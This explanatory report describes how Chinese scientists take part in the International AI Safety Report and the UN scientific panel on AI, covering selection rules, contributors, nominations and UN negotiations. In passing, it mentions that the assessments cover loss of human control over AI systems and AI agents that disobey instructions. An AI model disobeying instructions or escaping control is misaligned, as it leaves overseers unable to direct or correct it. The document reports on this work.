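# China's involvement in the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

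## What the two assessments are and how members are chosen

Two international assessments review the science of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments, and Chinese scientists take part in both. For the International AI Safety Report, the Chinese government names one member of a panel that comments on drafts, and the chair has chosen two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing as advisers. Two of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are Chinese, the most the rules allow for any one country.

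Both assessments review existing research and summarize for policymakers what scientists know and dispute about AI. They involve no new experiments and make no policy recommendations. The International AI Safety Report (the Report) began with an interim version in May 2024 and has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in late 2025. The UN panel started work in early 2026 and published a preliminary report that July.

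Governments are formally represented in the International AI Safety Report but have little power over its content. The experts on the UN panel write its text themselves and promise not to take instructions from any government.

### The Bletchley summit

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to support an international network of research on its safety. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety*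 (2023) reports that Wu told the summit China was ready to do more to help build an international framework for governing AI.

The UK, as chair of the summit, announced the plan for a scientific report in a statement on the second day. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries represented at Bletchley, again including China, agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and took on the secretariat. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers used a softer verb, saying that all countries present "welcomed" the British initiative. China had thus signed up to the general aim and gone along with a British project to carry it out, but these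 texts did not oblige it to pay for the Report or accept the findings.

China was part of the effort to review published research from the start, but it did not join the smaller group of governments and AI companies that agreed on the same day to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. China's science ministry said afterwards that Wu had attended the second day's ministerial meeting, though Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and Wu was missing from the group photograph (The Japan Times, 2023).

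### How the Report chooses people and settles its text

The secretariat published the working rules in February 2024 as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, governments choose some of the people involved and the chair chooses the rest.

The government of each country that attended the Bletchley summit may nominate one person to the Expert Advisory Panel, and the UN nominates another. The European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, later gained seats too. The panel meets at least twice while each edition is being prepared and gives feedback on drafts.

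Bengio, the chair, chooses everyone else, including the writers and the senior advisers who guide them. The secretariat may suggest names, but Bengio decides. A Chinese researcher can therefore take part in the Report as either Beijing's nominee or Bengio's pick, and only the first needs the Chinese government's approval.

Disagreements follow a set path:

1. The chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus on the draft.
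2. If they fail, the chair decides, down to the wording of the final version.
3. Panel members then see a near-final text, and any who still disagree may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The third step is the only formal way for a government's nominee to get something into the Report against the chair's judgement, and it cannot be used to remove anything.

Governments nominate both officials and academics. The UK government's July 2025 membership notice, *International AI Safety Report*, lists many serving officials, including the American nominee, a Commerce Department lawyer, and the Kenyan nominee, a deputy director in the ICT ministry. China, like Brazil, Chile and India, nominated an academic, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The rules do not require members to serve in a personal capacity, or bar governments from telling their nominees what to say. Members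 review the draft, and the notice also gives them a task that the 2024 rules did not mention, which is to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

It is less clear which rules apply now. The 2024 rules covered only the interim version and the first full edition, and called for a review before any further editions. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that the January 2025 edition followed them and that no government or company influenced the content. The web page that holds the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), shows one change between February 2024 and July 2025, to the list of members, and no revised procedures. The Report has since moved to its own website.

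Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same arrangement for the February 2026 edition. More than 30 writers worked under the chair and had full discretion over the content, while the Expert Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only". Companies and civil society groups also reviewed the draft. The description of the process doesn't mention the right to have dissent printed, so it is unclear whether that right survived. The edition lists nominees from the European Union, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, which still had a nominee in July 2025.

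The UK has kept running the secretariat since the summit, and agreed with the participating countries to do so until they find a long-term international home for the Report. For the 2026 edition, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute shared the secretariat work with Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

### The UN panel

In September 2024, the UN's member states promised to create the UN panel in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, set up the panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus.

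Under the resolution, the panel has 40 members who serve for three years as individual experts, not as representatives of a government or employer. They review existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. They must produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and may add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others that the same resolution created. The co-chairs also answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

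UN Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call for members in September and October 2025, which drew more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technology reviewed them, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution required Guterres to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to candidates whom states put forward, but it gave no state a right to a seat.

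No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and every other country on the panel has one. The cap is restrictive for a country with as much AI research as China. China has 5% of the panel's 40 seats, but according to the panel's figures it has 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and, together with the United States, builds almost all the leading general-purpose models.

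Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures current. Members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each has promised neither to seek nor to accept instructions from any government. The International AI Safety Report has no published equivalent of these rules for its government nominees.

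The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain. The panel interprets this broadly, excluding autonomous weapons and any misuse of chemical and biological technology that touches on military matters.

The resolution does not specify how the 40 members should reach agreement. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on fuller rules and adopted a vague text instead. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, contrasts the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments set the procedures, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. The AI panel has to write its own procedures while it works.

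Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, find this worrying. (Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.) They ask whether states might filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's. That fear looks exaggerated, because the resolution contains no approval step and the United Nations, in its published Q&A on the panel, rules out any UN review or approval of the findings. Two of their other complaints are stronger. The panel had not published any member's declaration of interests, so outsiders cannot check what the Chinese members, or any others, disclosed. It also had not explained what happens when members disagree. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" that no member need endorse in full, and readers cannot tell who objected to what. The Report's 2024 rules are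 clearer on this point because they at least gave dissenters a footnote.

### What a government can and cannot do

| | The Report | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Each government nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel; the chair picks the writers and senior advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who decides the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
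| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| A government can | Comment on drafts through its nominee and, under the 2024 rules, have that person's dissent printed | Put candidates forward, vote on appointments, question the co-chairs |
| A government cannot | Choose the writers or block a finding | Instruct a member or approve the text |

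States do have the larger power to end the UN panel or change its terms. The General Assembly may consider the panel's future in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Funding could also give states influence, because the panel depends partly on voluntary donations. Its preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, as donors. China is not among them.

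### One chair, two scopes

Bengio leads both efforts. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the UN panel's members elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio has much more power over the Report, where he makes the final decisions, than over the UN panel, where he is one of 40 members and shares the chair.

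By then Bengio had already narrowed the Report's scope to make room for the new body. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition drops these and covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems. Bengio and colleagues list the UN panel among the assessments that this narrower scope is meant to complement.

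The Report no longer covers the broader subjects, but the UN panel covers both those and frontier AI. Its preliminary report deals with schools, jobs, languages and children's rights, as well as AI agents that disobey instructions and the lack of reliable ways to control them. It cites the 2026 Report and adopts one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", which is that policymakers who wait for solid proof of a risk may get it too late to act. Tucker and colleagues complain that frontier AI and catastrophic risk crowd out the harms of systems already in use, and they attribute this emphasis to the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

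Several people besides Bengio have roles in both bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Report, sits on the UN panel, as do two of the Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the Report, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. No Chinese participant has a role in both. The UN panel's two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, are not among the 2026 Report's writers or senior advisers, and neither of them was China's nominee to it.

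## Chinese contributors to the International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

Four people at institutions in mainland China have worked on the Report. The Chinese government nominated one of them, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio chose the other three. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, is a writer. All four contributed to the interim report of May 2024, and no one else from a mainland institution has been listed as a contributor since.

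### Edition by edition

The table counts people by where they work, because the Report lists affiliations but not nationalities. The count therefore excludes Chinese citizens at American universities and includes foreigners at Beijing organisations. The totals include the chair, the writing team, the advisers and one person for each seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, but not the secretariat or outside reviewers.

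| Edition | Government nominee | Senior advisers | Writers | Mainland organisations credited | Hong Kong (separate) | Mainland share of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Zeng | Yao, Zhang | Ng | None | Fung (senior adviser), Khalatbari (writer) | 4 of 76 (5.3%) |
| First full report, January 2025 | Zeng | Yao, Zhang | Ng | Zhipu (reviewer), Concordia AI (thanked) | Khalatbari (writer) | 4 of 96 (4.2%) |
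| First key update, October 2025 | Seat, no name printed | Yao, Zhang | None | None | None | 3 of 75 (4.0%) |
| Second key update, November 2025 | Seat, no name printed | Yao, Zhang | None | None | None | 3 of 70 (4.3%) |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Seat, no name printed | Yao, Zhang | Ng | No company | None | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |

Mainland China's share of contributors has stayed between 4% and a little over 5%, about the same as China's share of the UN panel. It was highest in the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which lists 76 people, including Bengio and four from the mainland. Both full editions also had four from the mainland but more contributors overall. The UK government's January 2025 edition, for example, lists 96 people, including the same four. The two updates each had only three from the mainland.

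The later figures are less certain. The February 2026 report cites more than 100 experts, but its contributor pages list only 92 people and panel seats. If the higher number is right, mainland China's share was just under 4%.

The two 2025 updates don't list the panel's members or the countries with seats. The table is based on the assumption that China kept its seat, since it had one in July 2025 and again in February 2026. The UK government's October update lists 42 people outside the panel, and its November update lists 37. On both lists, Yao and Zhang are the only two people from mainland China.

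The interim report had two contributors from Hong Kong, both at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Including them would raise the report's figure to 6 of 76, or 7.9%. Leila Khalatbari was a writer for the interim report and the January 2025 edition. Pascale Fung was a senior adviser for the interim report. The January 2025 edition also credits her, but it lists only Meta, the American company she had joined by then, as her employer. Neither woman is on the later lists, nor is anyone else from Hong Kong.

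Mainland researchers are better represented among the advisers than among the writers. In February 2026 they were two of the 24 senior advisers, and the only two at Asian universities. (Alice Oh of KAIST in South Korea had advised on the interim report and the January 2025 edition.) Ng was the only mainland researcher among the 33 writers, at least ten of whom worked at American universities or think tanks. The updates had writing teams of 18 and 13 people, none of whom worked in mainland China.

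### The government's nominee

Zeng, or Zeng Yi in Chinese name order, is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation. He researches brain-inspired AI and the ethics, safety and governance of AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, he is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on two Chinese national committees on AI governance and ethics. He has served on expert groups on AI ethics for UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

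Zeng was also a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the UN panel.

As a panel member, Zeng could comment on an edition at two stages. Bengio writes in the foreword to the interim report that the Expert Advisory Panel helped shape the report's scope and later gave feedback on the full draft. The 2024 rules also let Zeng put a disagreement on record.

The British government highlighted China's involvement when it announced the first panel. Its *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* listed China third, after the UK and the United States, among the "leading AI nations" with experts on the panel.

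China has also changed its nominee less than some other countries. The UK government's 2024 rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each AI summit. By July 2025, after summits in Seoul and Paris, the UK government's list showed new nominees for the United States and the UK, but still showed Zeng for China. The February 2026 edition names only the countries and organisations with seats and refers readers to a website for the members. Nothing suggests that Beijing had replaced Zeng by then, but the edition doesn't confirm that he was still a member.

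### The people Bengio chose

Bengio already knew Yao and Zhang when he picked them. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the three and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where scientists from China and elsewhere agree on joint statements about the dangers of AI. The participant pages of *International Dialogues on AI Safety* show that Zeng signed the statements from the first three meetings, in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The Chinese government and Bengio chose people for the Report separately, but the scientists they chose had already worked together.

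Yao is a theoretical computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2000 and moved from Princeton to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

Outside the Report, both men have spoken publicly about severe risks from AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese-language news item from Zhang's institute, describes the fifth meeting of the dialogues, held in London in April 2026. The scientists there warned that within a year, non-state groups with limited technical skill might be able to use some of the cyberattack methods that states have. They called on governments to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

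Under the 2024 rules, senior advisers give the writers "direction, advice, and support". The 2026 edition describes a narrower job, in which senior advisers review a consolidated draft and the chair and writers take up their comments "where appropriate". Advisers can suggest changes but not insist on them. Yao and Zhang are among the 16 of the original 26 senior advisers who have stayed through all five publications.

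Ng is the only one of the four whose role was to write the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng* describes her as a senior program manager at Concordia AI, where she publishes research on AI safety in China and manages the organisation's work with the UN and the AI summits. She also works on "Track II" dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from different countries. She previously worked with Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations at Peking University.

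Ng is one of only four people from the interim report's 16-person writing group who were also in the writing group in February 2026. The others are Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Vasilios Mavroudis. Ng missed both 2025 updates, as did most of the people who wrote the January 2025 edition.

Bengio could probably have found more senior Chinese researchers for the Report if he had wanted them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which draws on the Report, has a 14-member steering committee that includes Bengio. Five of its members work in mainland China: Yao, Zhang, Lan Xue of Tsinghua, Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. That is a far higher share than in any part of the Report. But joining a steering committee is a much smaller commitment than writing a long report, and nothing public shows whom Bengio invited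 to work on the Report or who turned him down.

### Outside reviewers

The full editions name the companies and civil society groups that commented on drafts. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, was the only Chinese company among the 14 listed in January 2025. It is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The secretariat also thanked Concordia AI for its support and comments, listing it alongside six individuals.

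The February 2026 edition lists 18 companies, none of them from mainland China. It no longer lists Zhipu, Shutterstock (an image company) or Lelapa AI (a South African developer). Seven companies are new, including OpenAI and two South Korean firms, Naver and LG AI Research.

The 2026 edition does not credit Concordia AI separately, though Ng's affiliation still appears beside her name. Neither Concordia AI nor Zeng's Beijing institute is among the civil society reviewers. The edition also lists dozens of informal reviewers without their affiliations, so some could be in China.

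### First-hand accounts

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, held the same kind of seat as Zeng. He says in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that Ireland objected to earlier drafts because it wanted them to cover AI's effect on human rights. The team in the UK dealt with this in later versions. A government nominee could therefore get the text changed just by commenting on it.

Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group with Ng, led a section on open AI models and based it on a workshop held in September 2023, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

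None of the four Chinese contributors seems to have published anything comparable. Ng comes closest, because her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists her as a writer for the Report, but nothing public ties her to any passage. Her background suggests that she may have written about international cooperation or Chinese AI policy, though this is a guess.

Profiles of Zeng by Responsible AI UK and the Singapore Conference on AI (*Yi Zeng*, 2025) list his UN, UNESCO and World Health Organization roles but don't mention the Report. The second dates from April 2025, when he had been on the panel for more than a year. Perhaps he, or whoever wrote the profiles, thought the role was minor. The public record of Zeng, Yao and Zhang's work on the Report consists only of their names and affiliations.

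Outsiders have no way to tell how much the four Chinese contributors added to the report. The published editions don't match contributors to passages, and they carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views. The secretariat collects the panel's comments, but the 2024 rules don't require it to publish them.

### Since February 2026

No other full edition or key update of the Report seems to have come out between February and early December 2026. The interim report was published ahead of the AI summit in Seoul, and the two full editions ahead of the summits in Paris and India. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates of the next summit as 21 and 22 June 2027. If the pattern holds, a third full edition would appear in the first half of that year.

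China could have changed its nominee after the summit in India, when the panel's membership would have been due for another review under the 2024 rules. There has been no public sign that it did.

Zeng also led a separate assessment of the risks and governance of frontier AI, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026). The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose AI committee he co-chairs, published it in November 2026. It lists dozens of contributors from China and abroad. The second author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

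## How two Chinese scientists joined the UN panel

Jian Wang and Haitao Song (Wang Jian and Song Haitao in Chinese name order) have been members of the UN panel since 12 February 2026. Wang founded the cloud-computing business of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and now directs a research institute in Zhejiang province. Song runs an applied AI institute in Shanghai. Neither is known for work on AI safety. China voted for the membership list that included them, but there is no public evidence that it formally nominated either man.

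### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres set up in October 2023, proposed the panel. The advisory body had 39 members from 33 countries, including academics, technology executives and government officials, according to Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, a Chinese-language article by two Fudan University researchers. Its two Chinese members were Zeng, China's nominee to the Report, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, from Zeng's research group, lists his post on the body.

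The advisory body published its final report on 19 September 2024. According to IISD (2026), a think tank that follows UN negotiations, the report's recommendations included an international panel to give governments impartial scientific knowledge about AI. Three days later, the member states promised in the Global Digital Compact to create one.

China already wanted the UN to lead on AI. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping backed talks within the UN on an international body to govern the technology, and Chinese officials have since called the UN the "main channel" for this work. China led the General Assembly's second resolution on AI, in July 2024, after the United States led the first that March. China's resolution was about capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Chinese diplomats have repeatedly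 raised that subject when discussing the panel.

### The argument over nominations

The Global Digital Compact left the panel's size, membership and rules to a later resolution, which took from January to August 2025 to negotiate. The main dispute was over how close governments should be to the panel.

The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, wanted governments to have more influence over the panel. Oweke writes that the bloc asked for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed much more easily that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

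Early proposals differed substantially from the final design. In February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) suggested an open nomination process under a selection committee. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the first full draft, from March, which had two tiers. Member states would elect 40 advisers through the General Assembly to contribute to the panel's work, but the Secretary-General would appoint the 20 experts who oversaw everything the panel produced.

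Delegations went through that draft five times and its first revision three times, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. By June, the two tiers had become a single panel of 40, with the Secretary-General recommending the members and the General Assembly appointing them. But the later drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) kept changing how much weight a state's nomination would carry and how many members one country could have, both of which affected China.

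| Text | Date in 2025 | Nominations by states | Limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, second revision | 4 June | "Due consideration" | None |
| United Nations, third revision | 24 June | "Due consideration" | Two per nationality |
| United Nations, fourth revision | 17 July | Not mentioned | Two per affiliation |
| UN General Assembly, final resolution | 26 August | "Due consideration" | Two per nationality or affiliation |

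The fourth revision would have been the worst for a government that wanted its nominations to count, but it would also have allowed China more than two members. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who led the talks, tried to get this version agreed. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put it under a "silence procedure", which meant it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The General Assembly adopted a different text almost six weeks later, so at least one delegation presumably objected. The public documents don't show which delegation objected or who wanted the limit on nationality back.

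The bloc got part of what it wanted. Guterres had to consider the people states put forward, but governments got no power to guide the panel's work. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the bloc, said that the group's flexibility should not be mistaken for a willingness to compromise on its priorities (Group of 77, 2025). Capacity-building came first among these priorities, which also included "meaningful participation in nomination processes".

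The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. But it was willing to force a vote that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### What China itself asked for

China's part in these talks is hard to separate from the bloc's. Kenya represented the group throughout the eight months, and Oweke attributes the demands to the bloc without saying which members pressed for them. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández asked delegations to upload their statements to e-deleGATE, the UN's online platform for diplomats, but no Chinese statement from the talks seems to be public. The UN's summary of the August meeting doesn't record a separate speech by China.

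China therefore belonged to a bloc that wanted governments to have a link to the panel, but it is not clear that China itself pushed for one. It might have cared more about capacity-building or been content to let others argue for a larger government role.

China did comment in its own name a month after the resolution passed. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called it "a significant step forward in global AI governance" and praised Guterres and the negotiators. Ma wanted developing countries to have a greater voice and warned against overstretching the concept of national security. He didn't mention nominations or the panel's independence from governments.

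### Did China nominate Wang and Song?

Candidates could answer Guterres's open call without a government's backing. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* doesn't name the unsuccessful candidates from the pool of more than 2,600, or identify which of the 40 successful ones a state had put forward.

Many descriptions of the list Guterres announced on 4 February 2026 use "nominated" loosely. IISD writes "China (two nominations)", but it writes the same of Germany and the United States, so it is evidently counting names on the list. *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (Lennon, 2026), a UN News article, describes all 40 candidates as "nominated to the General Assembly", which refers to Guterres's recommendation. *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (Yao, Xin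 and colleagues, 2026), an article from a Fudan University research centre, calls Wang and Song "nominees". None of these sources claims that the Chinese government nominated the two men.

There is slightly better evidence that Russia nominated an expert. At the February meeting, Ukraine objected to "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The expert was Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The phrase is from the UN's summary, not a direct quotation, so it may be loose too, but it suggests that some governments used their right to nominate.

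China may have done the same. Wang and Song both run institutes with government backing, so they probably had at least informal approval from officials before joining a UN body. This is a guess, and informal approval is not a formal nomination. It is therefore safer to call them "Chinese members" than "China's nominees", a term that is accurate for Zeng because the Chinese government fills Zeng's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel.

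When the list came out, Zhang Linghan told China Daily that the panel would give policymakers an objective assessment of AI and also aimed to trigger a coordinated response in a global AI crisis (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). The founding resolution gives the panel no such emergency role.

### Wang Jian

Wang, born in 1962, is an engineer and executive best known as the founder and architect of Alibaba Cloud. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026) credits him with pioneering a distributed cloud architecture organised around data and being among the first to propose that computing should be a public service.

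In 2017 Wang founded the Yunqi Science and Technology Innovation Foundation. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, which the Zhejiang provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. His entry in the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists these posts but no work on AI safety, ethics or governance.

### Song Haitao

Song, born in 1986, is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. He set it up in 2019 with support from the Shanghai city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he had studied. Some English-language reports also call him president or dean of the university, apparently because of a mistranslation. His institute is separate from the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Bowen Zhou runs.

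Most of Song's work is about getting AI and robots into industry. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026), a profile from Song's own institute, says the institute has helped start more than 20 technology companies. His team has contributed to more than 100 international, national and industrial standards. He co-leads a national standards group on humanoid robots and leads the Chinese side of a working group on high-performance computing and AI among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies.

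Song has more experience of international policy than Wang, judging by Wang's UN biography. The profile credits Song with "advocating for Chinese perspectives" in international discussions of AI policy. He also leads an industrial AI centre in Shanghai that works with more than 30 countries and helps draft proposals for international standards.

One of those proposals, on safety requirements for humanoid robots, is the closest either man's published profile comes to AI safety. Such standards are mostly meant to stop robots from injuring people nearby, and they have little to do with the risks that dominate the Report, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or losing control of very capable systems.

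### How they compare with other members

The Report's Chinese contributors have a very different background. Zeng, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have all signed joint statements on the dangers of AI, and Ng works for an AI safety organisation. Wang's career is most like that of Zhang, who also held a senior post at a large Chinese internet company before running a research institute.

This difference probably comes largely from how the two bodies choose people. Bengio picked advisers for a report about the risks of advanced AI, and he already knew Yao and Zhang through meetings on that subject. The UN wanted a panel that could also cover health, jobs and economic development, and Guterres had to balance geography and gender. Experts in cloud computing and industrial AI suited those requirements well.

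The two American members are not safety specialists either. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota uses AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder is a computational linguist with a lifetime achievement award in her field. Both are university professors, whereas Wang and Song head institutes with close ties to industry and local government. Members from other countries provide most of the panel's safety expertise. They include Bengio, Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency, and Maximilian Nickel, a German research director at Meta who works on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

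China and the United States have two members each, but American institutions are much better represented. The limit covers nationality and employer, but not the country where someone works. According to the UN's biographies, at least six members listed under other countries hold posts at universities in the United States:

- Hoda Heidari (Iran) at Carnegie Mellon
- Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal) and Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia) at Princeton
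- Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis) at Washington University in St. Louis
- Silvio Savarese (Italy) at Stanford
- Maria Ressa (Philippines) at Columbia

Oweke also counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, and none of the four seems to be listed as American. According to the same biographies, only Wang and Song have posts at Chinese institutions. The panel therefore has many members with inside knowledge of American AI research but only two with inside knowledge of China's.

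### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, approving it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United States asked for the vote and opposed the list, even though two Americans were on it, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Paraguay also voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

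The UN's summary lists no objections to Wang or Song. The only objection it lists to an individual member is Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov.

This time China spoke for itself, and its representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development in how it works and what it publishes. The UN's summary of the speech doesn't mention safety or risk.

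Speaking for the Group of 77, Uruguay also called for affordable financing, technology transfer and fair access to data, and wanted the panel's advice to help developing countries manage risks (Group of 77, 2026). China aligns itself with the bloc, but the UN's record of China's own speech does not include these points.

### China's requests since the appointment

In May 2026, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, spoke at a meeting of a group of countries that China and Zambia lead. He said that the group should "advance the Scientific Panel on AI" and the Global Dialogue, and that AI must not become a game for rich countries (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

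China made more detailed requests on 19 June, when Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), China's representative supported the panel's independence and scientific neutrality. The representative again asked for capacity-building to be a core item, called for more sharing of AI knowledge and open-source technology, and warned against an AI "iron curtain".

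China also wanted the panel's recommendations to be "practical, effective, and actionable". About an hour earlier, Bengio had told the same meeting that the panel would not make any recommendations, because they would quickly politicize it. The bloc had also asked for recommendations, but India, a member, urged the panel to stay away from "policy prescription".

### What Wang and Song have done on the panel

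Almost none of Wang and Song's individual work on the panel is public. The members first met in March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April, but there is no public attendance list for that meeting. Bengio told the General Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week while writing the preliminary report.

Members did the writing in seven working groups, which they chose by ranking their preferences:

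1. Advances in AI science
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic effects
4. Security and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. Management practices, capacity-building and reliability

The UN has not said which working groups Wang and Song joined. Every member could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts, so even a list of groups would not show everything they worked on. It is also unknown whether either man belonged to the smaller editorial group, which had at least one volunteer from each working group and made urgent decisions about the text.

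Bengio explained how the panel handled disagreement, although Tucker and colleagues later complained that the panel had not done so. Before publication, each member could read the whole report and either approve it or have an objection printed at the end. No single member could block it. Nobody used the right to object, so Wang and Song presumably both accepted the final text.

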